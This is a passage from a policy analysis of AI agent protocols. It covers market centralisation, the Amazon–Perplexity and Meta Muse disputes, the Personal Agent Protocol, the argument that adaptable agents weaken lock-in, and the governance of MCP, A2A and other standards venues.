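Mark Nottingham argues in RFC 9518 (2023), written in a personal capacity, that engineers can make a decentralised service possible but can do little to make the market keep it that way. His argument casts doubt on some people's hope that open protocols will keep power spread out because anyone can use them. He calls a function centralised when one party or a small group can observe, control or profit from its use to the exclusion of others. He considers some centralisation useful, such as having one coordinator to ensure that no two organisations hold the same domain name.

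Email is an obvious test of whether an open system stays decentralised. Its protocols are open, and anyone can run a server that exchanges messages with all the others. Yet *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) found that Google and Microsoft handled the mail of more than a third of popular domains. Spam is a large part of the reason. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can recognise a new spam campaign quickly, while the operator of a small server has to work hard to prove that its messages are legitimate.

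The large email providers can now set rules for everyone else. Since February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them with three standards that appeared between 2006 and 2015. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Many senders had ignored those standards for years, but Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This accountability hook had been optional, and it spread because a few companies were powerful enough to require it. Signed mandates could spread the same way if a few large merchants or wallets refused agents without them, but those companies would then also decide which hooks to leave out.

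Nottingham recommends designing protocols so that users can switch providers. A firm that owns its domain can move from Google to Microsoft and keep its email addresses, but a person with a gmail.com address cannot. Similarly, a publisher in the MCP Registry that uses its own domain in a server's name can leave GitHub without changing the name, but a name based on a GitHub account depends on keeping that account.

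### How browser makers came to police certificates

No single organisation controls web certificates. Dozens issue them, and a browser accepts a certificate from any issuer on its trusted list. This spreads out the work but creates a serious weakness, because any issuer on the list can vouch for almost any website. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created more than 500 false certificates. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt within a month.

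They later acted against much bigger companies. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, after finding repeated failures in its checks. Symantec sold its certificate business for about $950 million. In 2024 Google and Mozilla decided to stop accepting new certificates from Entrust.

Browser makers have this role because a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost useless, not because a protocol gave it to them. In 2019 browser makers proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, and most issuers voted against it in the industry's joint forum. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and the issuers had to comply. When the forum voted in 2025 on reducing the limit in stages to 47 days, no issuer voted against it.

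The short lifetimes are partly a response to the failure of revocation. For years browsers checked with the issuer whether a certificate was still valid, but they normally accepted it if they got no reply, since otherwise a fault at the issuer could make thousands of websites unreachable. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check. Businesses that relied on a registry of revoked agents would face the same choice. If hotels accept bookings whenever the registry is down, attackers will try to take it down, and if they refuse, one broken registry will stop all bookings.

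Browser makers have mostly used their power well, and the web is safer for it. Publishing their rules helps, as does Mozilla's practice of discussing problems with issuers in public. But only a few companies hold this power, with Chrome alone accounting for around two thirds of browsing, and website owners have no vote. Although issuing certificates was decentralised, the makers of the software that checks them still became gatekeepers.

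### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Recent disputes over shopping agents raise the more basic question of whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to enter a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and so broke both Amazon's terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

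On 9 March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon, finding that users' permission was not enough if Amazon had refused access. An appeals court paused the order eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the users who had accessed Amazon, through their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. The court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

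This looks like a narrow victory for the user's right to choose an agent. The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon may have other claims. The judges limited their decision to one meaning of "access" and to the facts before them, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman notes that websites need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, and that they will claim more than they need.

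Amazon soon used its technical means against Muse, an agent that Meta launched on 8 September and that people downloaded more than 730,000 times in five days. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse and then blocked the agent on 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amazon did so because Muse did not identify itself as an agent when buying, though Amazon's terms require agents to do so in each web request, and because it could open a user's account pages and purchase history when the user asked.

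The August ruling may not help Meta much. Comet's users reached Amazon from their own computers, but Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A court could therefore decide that Meta, rather than the user, was accessing Amazon.

Amazon's demand for identification is reasonable, and many of the identity schemes have a similar purpose. But Amazon also has a commercial motive to keep agents out. By November 2025, it had blocked crawlers from several AI companies. In Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands and retailers adapt to AI shopping agents, said that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not just the back end of the internet. If identifying itself only makes an agent easier to block, its maker has a reason to disguise it. Identity standards will therefore work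 better if agents that identify themselves get something in return, such as a right of access on published terms.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, offered a set of such terms in their Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Its first partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. According to the protocol's website, either a company currently blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as the user and can do anything the user can.

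Under Poppy, each company publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed place on its own website. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, but show reservations only after the guest signs in and require the guest's approval for a booking. Guests sign in on the hotel's own page and choose whether the agent can only view information or also make changes. Either side can withdraw the permission later. A company can also let agents sign in with the user's password, which brings back part of the old problem.

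Version 1.0 followed on 13 November. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) gives an example from the specification in which a company labels a permission as allowing irreversible changes, so that the agent can warn the user before asking for it. But signed approvals, and payments that depend on them, are still planned. A company using Poppy therefore can't yet demand the kind of proof that AP2's mandates provide, unless it adds its own check. The bank service Mercury, for example, puts agents' transfer requests through the account's usual approval rules.

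Poppy has spread unusually quickly because platforms adopted it for their customers. Every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically, and Muse looks for it on every site it visits. More than 100 companies have joined as design partners. Actual use is more limited, though. On 17 November, the files at the three Shopify stores and the bank service that PyTorchKR checked still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0.

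Poppy needs no central registry, and anyone can use the specification under an open licence. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026), a commercial adviser, still expects power to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. Neely thinks most customers will accept the recommended defaults. The Shopify case makes that plausible, because one company's decision changed what a huge number of shops tell agents without each shop having to act. A shop that didn't want to deal with Muse would first have to notice the file.

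The protocol also spreads the power to revoke very unevenly. A shop can block a fraudulent agent only from that shop, and a user can withdraw only their own permission. If something went wrong with Muse everywhere at once, Meta could stop it in its own cloud within minutes. But Poppy names nobody who could do the same to an agent that a criminal ran on private computers.

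## Whether adaptable agents weaken lock-in

Agents may make it cheaper to leave an entrenched standard, because software that can read a specification and write code can also translate between two standards. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents make data exchange between any two digital services cheap and almost impossible to prevent.

The argument that adaptable agents weaken lock-in rests on two things agents can do. Given descriptions of two systems, an agent can work out that one company's "arrival_date" is another's "check_in", and write code that converts one to the other. Ordinary software can then run that code repeatedly without calling the model again. Agents can also use websites designed for people, by reading pages, filling in forms and clicking buttons. An agent may therefore be able to book a room through a hotel's web page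 even if the hotel offers outside programs no official way to connect.

If outsiders can build such connections themselves, dominant companies gain much less from keeping their systems incompatible with their rivals'.

### How well agents use websites

Marro and Torr's main evidence comes from WebArena, a test with 812 tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. The best success rate among agents rose from 8.87 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to a human score of 78.24 per cent.

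Agents have since passed that score. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the Japanese company NEC that completed 75.7 per cent of WebArena's 812 tasks. The human score came from only 179 of those tasks, on which NEC's agent scored 80.4 per cent. The researchers corrected the automatic grading by hand, so comparisons with other systems may be slightly uneven.

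Agents do less well on newer tests. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) sets 300 tasks on 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Airbnb and Google Flights. Some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch a video, and 96 involve more than one application. The best agents, using GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3 per cent. *CAP* (2026) tested older models on harder tasks across several websites, and agents fully completed only 2 to 8 per cent. People managed 10 per cent, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than any weakness specific to agents.

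These results do not fully support the claim that agents can connect "any two services". If a booking needed one step on each of two websites, and an agent had an independent 75.7 per cent chance of completing each step, the agent would complete both about 57 per cent of the time. A company would be unlikely to trust its accounts to such an unreliable connection.

The tests also measure how well agents navigate unfamiliar websites, which is slightly different from translating between agent protocols. MCP and A2A have published specifications, so an adapter between them is mostly code that programmers can test once and reuse. Agents are probably more reliable at writing such code than at navigating unfamiliar websites, but Marro and Torr give no success rate for translation between agent protocols.

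### Protocols that agents write for themselves

Agents might also agree on a new format whenever they need one, so no single format has to last. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a protocol designed for this purpose. In one demonstration, a tour company's agent needed forecasts from a weather service's agent.

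1. The tour agent asks for the forecast in ordinary English, and the weather agent answers in English. Both need a language model for every exchange.
2. After several exchanges, the tour agent proposes a fixed format. The agents settle on a request with a place and a date, and a reply with the temperature, the rainfall and one of four weather conditions.
3. They record the format in a "protocol document", a plain-text description that any other agent can read. A hash of the text serves as its name, so no central body has to assign one.
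4. Each agent writes code to handle its side. Later forecasts need no language model to transmit them.

Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043, compared with about $0.020 for each exchange in English, so the format paid for itself by the third use. In a larger test, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents for services such as hotels, taxis and restaurants. The requests cost $36.23 in ordinary language and $7.67 with Agora. The test is good evidence about cost but not about trust, because the researchers had connected the agents to one another in advance and none was trying to cheat.

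ANP's "meta-protocol" layer works similarly. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how one agent says what it needs and proposes formats, and the other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal. Once they agree, each generates code, and they test it together before using it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and would be enormously expensive if agents did it for every exchange. They want agents to save and share the results, but have not worked out what would give agents a reason to share.

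Negotiated formats are still unusual. Sander and colleagues compared nine protocols and found that only Agora and ANP let agents negotiate formats while running, and that doing so adds considerable processing and delay.

Such formats may also leave people with less control. In Agora's larger test, a restaurant's agent passed a food order to a delivery service's agent, which consulted a traffic agent. No agent had information about the roles of agents it didn't deal with directly, much as the traveller may not know who is providing the taxi. Agents that negotiate to save money have no reason to add a field for the user's approval unless someone instructs them to.

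### The two-protocol race with adapters

Arthur's model of two competing protocols can show how much adapters might matter. In the earlier example, each adopter added 0.1 to a protocol's value, and the market locked in once one protocol led by more than 20 adopters. Now suppose an adapter gives each company 90 per cent of the benefit of the other protocol's network. A company that prefers B will choose A when

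8 + 0.1 × (A's adopters + 0.9 × B's adopters) > 10 + 0.1 × (B's adopters + 0.9 × A's adopters).

This simplifies to 0.01 × A's lead > 2, so A now has to lead by more than 200. Each extra adopter still makes A more attractive, but by only a tenth as much as before, because B's users can reach most of A's network too.

With adapters, the lead needed to end the race is about ten times as large, but the race lasts about 92 times as long on average. The lead rises and falls at random, so the average time it takes to reach a given size grows with the square of that size. One protocol gets 21 ahead after an average of 21² = 441 adopters without adapters, and 201 ahead after an average of 201² = 40,401 with them.

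| Share of the other network's benefit | Lead needed for lock-in | Average adopters before lock-in | Chance that A wins if a sponsor signs up its first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More than 20 | 441 | 74% |
| 50% | More than 40 | 1,681 | 62% |
| 90% | More than 200 | 40,401 | 52% |
| 99% | More than 2,000 | About 4 million | 50% |

In a market of 10,000 companies with 90 per cent adapters, the chance that either protocol ever locks in is about 9 per cent. The last column matters most for people who hope to influence agent standards early. It shows that signing up ten companies at the start makes a large difference without adapters and almost none with very good ones.

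These figures depend on strong assumptions. Half the companies prefer each protocol, they arrive in random order, and they choose by current value without trying to predict the winner. The adapter is also free, available from the start and equally good in both directions. If most companies preferred A, its lead would grow steadily and could reach 200 quickly.

An adapter that works in only one direction can make lock-in more likely. Suppose users of standard A get 90 per cent of the benefit of standard B's network, but B's users get nothing from A's. When B has 100 adopters, A needs only 31 to attract companies that prefer B, because A's users can reach nearly everyone. A large company could therefore gain by letting its own agents connect to rivals' networks while keeping rivals' agents out of its own.

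### Whether adapters would last

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that translating between protocols is a long-term solution. They argue that adapters break when protocols change, give attackers another target, and become hard to maintain as protocols multiply. Nine protocols, for example, could need 36 adapters, one for each pair. Sharma and colleagues would prefer all agent protocols to share a few simple features based on existing web technology.

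Marro and Torr would reply that agents can rewrite broken adapters themselves. They suggest that companies publish machine-readable lists of changes and that developers share tested examples of common connections. But they accept that agents can omit fields or match the wrong ones, corrupting data without anyone noticing. For example, an agent could confuse dollars with cents in an AP2 spending limit.

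The objection seems strong against adapters that each company generates for itself and never reviews, and weaker against shared adapters that many companies test. But even a well-tested adapter can't pass on information that the other protocol doesn't support, which might include a record of the user's approval.

Real migrations provide little evidence. The clearest case is the merger of IBM's ACP into A2A, about four months after ACP's release. IBM made the decision, and ACP's users had good reason to follow. Nobody seems to have published how many of them moved, or how much money or effort it took. The merger is therefore evidence that a sponsor can end a young protocol quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether users could leave an established one against its sponsor's wishes.

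Some of the best evidence that connecting protocols takes little work comes from Sharma and colleagues, although they oppose translation layers. They added their shared features to A2A, ACP and Agora with about 200 lines of code per protocol, and agents using different protocols could then find one another and work together. In a test with two agents, the changes added about 1 millisecond to A2A's delay and 3 milliseconds to ACP's, while the language model took 3.3 seconds to reply. Their prototype required changes to the protocols' own software, which an outsider could make only to a private copy.

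### What translation cannot supply

Suppose the traveller's agent has an AP2 mandate, but the airline uses a rival payment protocol. An adapter can copy the price, the dates and the passenger's name into the airline's format, but the mandate's signature won't match the rewritten message. The adapter could attach the original mandate, but the airline would need software to check it. Or the adapter's operator could sign the new version with its own key, but the airline would have to trust the operator to have copied the terms faithfully.

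Even if the airline can read and check the mandate, several questions remain:

- Does the airline accept whoever vouched for the traveller's key as a trust root?
- Who pays under the card network's rules if the mandate turns out to be false?
- Would a court treat it as the traveller's consent?
- Is the airline willing to honour it at all?

Agent standards can produce two kinds of lock-in. Adapters, which translate between standards, weaken format lock-in, where companies stay with a standard because their software can process only its messages. They do little about institutional lock-in, where companies stay because banks, courts and business partners recognise that standard's credentials and have settled rules for them. Similarly, a doctor with a translated foreign diploma still can't practise until a medical regulator recognises the qualification.

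JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's technology law journal, similarly describes online platforms as institutions that set the rules of participation and enforce norms. Even an agent that can use every page of a marketplace is still subject to its rules when trading there.

ANP's design reflects the same division. Its agents can negotiate message formats, but they prove their identities in a fixed way. Chang and colleagues also reserve a separate key, called "humanAuthorization", for risky operations such as transferring money or disclosing private information. The user has to confirm each use, for example with a fingerprint. This hook works only if the agent's developer keeps the key out of the agent's reach and services reject the agent's ordinary key for risky operations, neither of which an adapter can ensure.

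Suppose that, in the two-protocol model, half of each adopter's 0.1 comes from being able to exchange messages and half from recognising the same credentials. An adapter that preserves 90 per cent of the first half and none of the second preserves 45 per cent overall. Lock-in then needs a lead of more than 36 adopters and takes 1,369 adopters on average, about three times as many as without an adapter. If the adapter preserved 90 per cent of both halves, lock-in would take about 92 times as many as without one.

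Adaptable agents therefore weaken the case for early action most at the tool layer, where MCP is mainly a way of formatting requests. They weaken it much less for identity, delegation and payments, which depend on what other organisations recognise. But institutional lock-in can end suddenly, as when Apple forced the issuers of web certificates to accept shorter certificate lifetimes. A card network could force a similar change to mandates.

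### Dependence on the agent's maker

If agents can connect to anything, users may depend less on any one service but more on the company that makes their agent. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in could shift in this way. They cite Agranat and Gal's *Fueling Concentration* (2025), whose own argument is about bargaining power.

An agent that shops for millions of people can take all their business away from a shop that refuses it a discount. A larger agent can therefore get better prices, which attract more users and increase its bargaining power. This power can also add up across products. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent that represents 20 per cent of the people buying torches, 15 per cent of those buying tomatoes and 10 per cent of those buying mugs. None of these shares would normally count as a monopoly, but a retailer that sells all three products would find the agent hard to refuse.

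Users could switch to a smaller agent, but they would lose the discounts. Adapters can't prevent that loss, because the discounts depend on how many customers the agent represents. Agranat and Gal do not present data on whether agents have won such discounts, so this remains a plausible theory. They also note that large agents could help buyers by bargaining harder with dominant sellers, if the agents' makers pass on the savings.

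Users seem to have a choice of capable models. *WebChallenger* (2026) combined small models that anyone can download and completed 56.3 per cent of WebArena's tasks without training them specifically for the test. The top system on Steel.dev's tracker of WebArena scores, at 74.3 per cent, also runs on a freely downloadable model. Such models make it harder for one company to control the technology, but they do not address Agranat and Gal's expectation that size will matter more than technical quality.

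Users may also stay with an agent because of what it has learned about them. Oyamada and colleagues gave their agent notes on how to do routine office tasks, taken from records of earlier successful attempts. With 48 such notes, its success rate at ordering from a catalogue rose from about 75 per cent to 99 per cent. The records came from agents standing in for real employees, but the result suggests that users who switched to a new agent could notice it performing worse. NEC's system stores these notes as pages that users can read and edit, so users could probably take them along. Other makers may have less reason to allow this.

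Dependence on an agent's maker matters for human control because the agent may also serve interests other than the user's. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers that influence an agent. The traveller's agent could follow every protocol correctly and still favour hotels that pay its maker. To make such favouritism easier to detect, Marro and Torr want agents to record which services they considered and why they chose one.

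### Correcting bad standards and avoiding good ones

Cheaper switching would make it easier to correct a bad standard. In the earlier example of 100 companies, the first company to move to a better protocol got a value of about 15, down from 20. If an adapter preserved 90 per cent of the benefit of dealing with the other 99, that company would get about 24. It would gain immediately, and so would each company that followed. A standard that gave agents no good way to ask for the user's approval might then last only a few years, rather than as long as IPv4.

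An adapter would help much less if the new protocol's main advantage were a signed record of every delegation, because the record would still stop at the first partner that didn't support the protocol.

When agents can switch protocols easily, developers can also avoid good standards more easily. Suppose a hotel accepts bookings through a protocol that requires the guest's signature, but also through an older protocol and a website that don't. A company that finds signatures inconvenient can design its agent to use one of the other routes. The guest is then only as well protected as the weakest route the hotel accepts. Before agents could adapt so easily, developers had some reason to stay with the protocol that required a signature, because building a second connection took more work.

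To prevent this, services would have to refuse important requests from unverified agents, however the requests arrive. A hotel could still let any agent look at rooms and prices, but require proof of the guest's permission for a booking that the guest can't cancel. Enforcing this requirement will get harder as agents become better at using pages designed for people, because the hotel may not be able to tell whether a request came from an agent or a guest.

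Refusing agents also harms users. Boulos (2025) argues that platforms already block agents arbitrarily, and that this threatens people's liberty as well as consumer choice. The disputes over shopping agents show that a shop may have commercial reasons to keep an agent out even when the user has authorised it. A rule that admitted any agent with valid proof, regardless of who made the agent, would make it harder for shops to exclude agents for such reasons.

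Marro and Torr suggest how this could work, building on the signed delegations that South and colleagues proposed. Software would check each action against the delegation before the agent took it, and could stop the agent or undo its actions if something went wrong. They warn that website owners without a standard way to set such limits may ban agents altogether. But if only one hotel required a signed delegation, it would probably lose bookings, so many hotels would have to adopt the rule at about the same time, or a card network they all depend on would have to require it.

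## Who writes the agent standards

A hotel that demanded a signed delegation would lose less business if the protocol itself required one. Who could add that requirement depends on the protocol. Eight engineers decide what goes into MCP. The FIDO Alliance's member companies now control how AP2 develops, and national standards bodies vote on the European standards that support the AI Act. Outsiders can comment in most of these processes, but few can vote.

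### What membership of the Agentic AI Foundation buys

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, sells membership in tiers. The table shows the prices for organisations that belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more. The member numbers are totals of the members listed in the Agentic AI Foundation's announcements from December 2025 to October 2026.

| Tier | Members | Price per year | Say in the foundation |
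|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat and a place on the technical committee |
| Gold | 50 | $200,000 | Can stand for a shared board seat |
| Silver | 195 | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of staff | Can join working groups and nominate people to committees |
| Associate | 51 | Free | Can take part and propose working groups, but has no vote or board seat |

Assuming no member has left or changed tier, these add up to 304, one short of the 305 members that the Agentic AI Foundation reported in October. Associate membership is only for non-profits, universities and government bodies, so about five in six members joined a paying tier.

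The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its Platinum members, filling all eight places. At list prices, they pay a total of $2.8 million a year and have eight board seats. The 50 Gold members pay a total of $10 million a year and share one seat, which went to Zhong Wu of Shopify in January 2026.

The board sets the foundation's strategy, and the technical committee reviews projects that want to join. Anyone can watch the committee's fortnightly meetings, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services. The foundation's seven working groups send their proposals to the board and the technical committee. One of these groups works on how agents can act independently while keeping a human in the loop.

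The day after the foundation launched, Melvin Carvalho wrote that it looked like "a pay for access model", in a reply to Cornejo (2025) in *Agentic AI Foundation*, a thread on a W3C mailing list. That is a fair description of the board but a less fair one of MCP, because no membership tier includes a vote on what the protocol contains.

### Eight people decide what goes into MCP

The Model Context Protocol's governance rules reserve no seats for companies. Two Lead Maintainers and six Core Maintainers vote on changes as individuals, and they keep their positions if they switch jobs. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers.

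Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, as does Core Maintainer Paul Carleton. The other Core Maintainers include engineers from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. No company owns a seat, but five of the foundation's eight Platinum members employ at least seven of the eight voters.

An outsider who wants to join them needs time more than money. Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* expects two to three months of useful work before someone becomes a member of the project, and at least six more before they can become a maintainer of one area. After that, they can join the core group only by invitation. The top role is for the project's founders and the successors they choose. Delimarsky joined Soria Parra in that role in April 2026, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced.

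Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to these rules. The amendment then needs at least five days for comments, the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, and the approval of the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. Model Context Protocol's *Governance Succession and Amendment* defends restricting proposals to Lead Maintainers as a way to prevent constant changes to the rules. The Lead Maintainers can also replace Core Maintainers, which weakens the two-thirds vote as a check.

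This concentration has an advantage for human control. Five votes and no veto would be enough to require every client to support questions to the user, whereas persuading 305 organisations could take years. But the same five votes could later remove the requirement.

### Three changes to MCP

Anyone may propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the later of two late-November 2026 versions of its *SEP Guidelines*, the proposer normally needs a working group to sponsor the proposal and must build a prototype that works. The maintainers then hold a recorded seven-day vote. More than half of all the maintainers must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under the slightly earlier version, the maintainers decided at their fortnightly meetings, and there was no written voting rule.

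Both versions require the author to record dissenting opinions. They also require an automated test for each MUST and SHOULD in a new protocol feature, or a documented reason for omitting the test. A test could easily check that a client supports questions to the user, but not that a person answered them.

One of the best-documented proposals is about how proposals themselves are handled. On 20 November 2025, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Soria Parra proposed moving all proposals from scattered discussion threads into files with a full edit history. Soria Parra was also the sponsor, the person who reviews a proposal and brings it to a vote. *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025) records that the Core Maintainers approved the change on 28 November by eight votes to none, in a poll on the chat service Discord. Approval took eight days, and one person co-wrote the proposal, reviewed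 it and presumably voted on it. This is harmless for a change in how proposals are filed, but it would be worrying for a change in what users have to approve.

Elicitation's URL mode, in which the user answers on a web page, came from outside the core group. Barbettini and Dawson proposed it in July 2025, days before Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the formal procedure. They worked at Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to users' accounts and so had a commercial interest in the change. Arcade says more than 50 people examined an earlier design for weaknesses. When MCP's June 2025 version included simple forms instead, the company reworked its idea as an addition to them. Model Context Protocol (2025) published the result in November. The public record lists no sponsor for the proposal. This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because a small company got a stronger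 form of consent into the protocol by developing the proposal itself.

The third proposal came from a Core Maintainer. Since 2024, MCP had included "sampling", which lets a server ask the user's application to run a prompt on its language model. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring sampling and two other little-used features. One reason was that few applications supported sampling, partly because doing it correctly meant building a human approval step. Van Gent both wrote and sponsored the proposal, and the idea had come from a meeting of core contributors. The July 2026 version of MCP adopted the proposal, and Model Context Protocol (2026) sets July 2027 as the earliest removal date.

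Servers that need a language model are now supposed to call one directly, which involves no user approval. Users probably lose little control, since a server that calls its own model no longer needs access to theirs, and Van Gent argues that removing sampling closes a route for attacks. The maintainers' reasoning matters more than the feature because it could also justify removing other approval steps. They counted human approval as part of a feature's burden, and a burdensome feature that few people use is a candidate for removal.

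By November 2026, the Model Context Protocol had 46 proposals listed as final or accepted. Three had "elicitation" in their titles, so the maintainers had given that feature some attention.

### A2A moves in with MCP

A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), argues that the protocol's supporters include direct competitors, who will keep cooperating only if no single participant is in control. The announcement describes no change in who approves A2A's specification. A2A's steering committee already drew its members from large technology firms.

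Axios suggested that having both protocols in one place could make it easier for companies to switch between AI providers. The arrangement also gives the same eight Platinum members seats on the board of the body that hosts both leading protocols. That board does not write either specification, but it has indirect influence through the budget, the working groups and the choice of new projects. The designers of a rival protocol could apply to join the Agentic AI Foundation, but its technical committee, whose members all represent Platinum companies, would review their application.

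### How the other venues decide

Identity, payments and auditing are mostly in the hands of older organisations, whose rules differ a great deal.

| Venue | Who may attend | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance | Members | Members in the higher tiers, then the board | From a few thousand dollars a year to tens of thousands |
| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs an agreement on intellectual property | Members, with one vote each | Free to attend; about $50 a year for an individual to vote |
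| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone | Chairs judge whether there is consensus, then a steering group approves | Free by email; several hundred dollars for a meeting in person |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Members and invited experts; anyone in a community group | Working groups by consensus, after review by all members | Community groups are free; membership costs from a few thousand dollars a year to more than $70,000 |
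| ISO/IEC | Experts chosen by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote each | Varies by country, from nothing to thousands of dollars |
| CEN-CENELEC | Experts from national bodies and some recognised interest groups | National bodies, with votes weighted by population | Varies by country |

The IETF has no members and does not count votes. A working group's chairs have to judge whether the group has dealt with each objection, so one person with a strong technical argument can hold up a proposal that most participants support. This helps outsiders who have enough skill and patience, but it does not help them get an item onto the agenda. For example, the IETF turned down the first request for a session on the auditing proposal.

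A vote costs the least at the OpenID Foundation, where an individual member's vote counts as much as a large company's. But members only vote yes or no on a finished text, and by then the working group that wrote it has usually settled everything important. Joining the group early therefore gives a member more influence than voting.

The FIDO Alliance is probably the hardest standards body for a campaign group to influence. Only members can join its working groups, although outsiders can comment on drafts once it publishes them. FIDO will decide what limits an AP2 mandate must have, and few decisions about agent standards affect consumers as directly.

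Anyone can join a W3C community group, but these groups cannot issue official W3C standards. Working groups write those, and W3C's member organisations review them. W3C's founder, Tim Berners-Lee, used to settle disputes that remained after the review, but a council has done so since 2023.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, produce AI standards through a joint committee. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, work in a similar way, but EU law gives organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment the right to take part. These organisations receive some EU funding but have no vote.

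### What governments have done

The US government has chosen to support industry's work rather than write agent protocols itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026. Its first outputs were a request for information on agent security and the concept paper on agent identity. NIST also planned meetings in April about obstacles to using AI in healthcare, finance and education. The initiative has mostly produced questions and advice, and its demonstration project was still being planned in November.

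This could still have a large effect. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a legal commentary from the month of the launch, predicts that voluntary guidance will gradually become an obligation as courts and regulators start to treat it as the normal standard of care. It notes that NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published in 2023, soon appeared in state law and federal purchasing rules. Law firms benefit when clients worry about new obligations, but the 2023 framework is a real precedent. The commentary also describes a strategic motive, since American companies would gain influence abroad if the world adopted open protocols they lead.

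In October 2026 NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate. It can take part in the foundation's work, but like every other associate it has no vote.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act, on ten subjects including record keeping and human oversight. The request predates MCP by 18 months and concerns whole AI systems, so it does not cover how agents exchange messages. The standards missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. A European standard on human oversight could still affect agent protocols indirectly, by giving companies a reason to buy software that records approvals.

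Chinese organisations are working both inside and outside the American-led venues. Huawei, Alibaba and Ant Group are Gold members of the foundation. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant to communicate with agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants through the same protocol. ANP's designers have taken their work to a W3C community group, and Chinese institutes have been drafting national standards for connecting agents. If those standards diverge from A2A, companies that operate in both markets will need adapters and may face different rules about who has to approve what.

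### How many members speak for the public

TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* and the foundation's August and October announcements together name 44 associates. About ten are universities, and at least five are US government agencies or national laboratories. Two are well-known advocates for the public. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for buyers, joined in May, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was on the list the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) published in August. Mozilla, the browser company owned by a non-profit, might count as a third.

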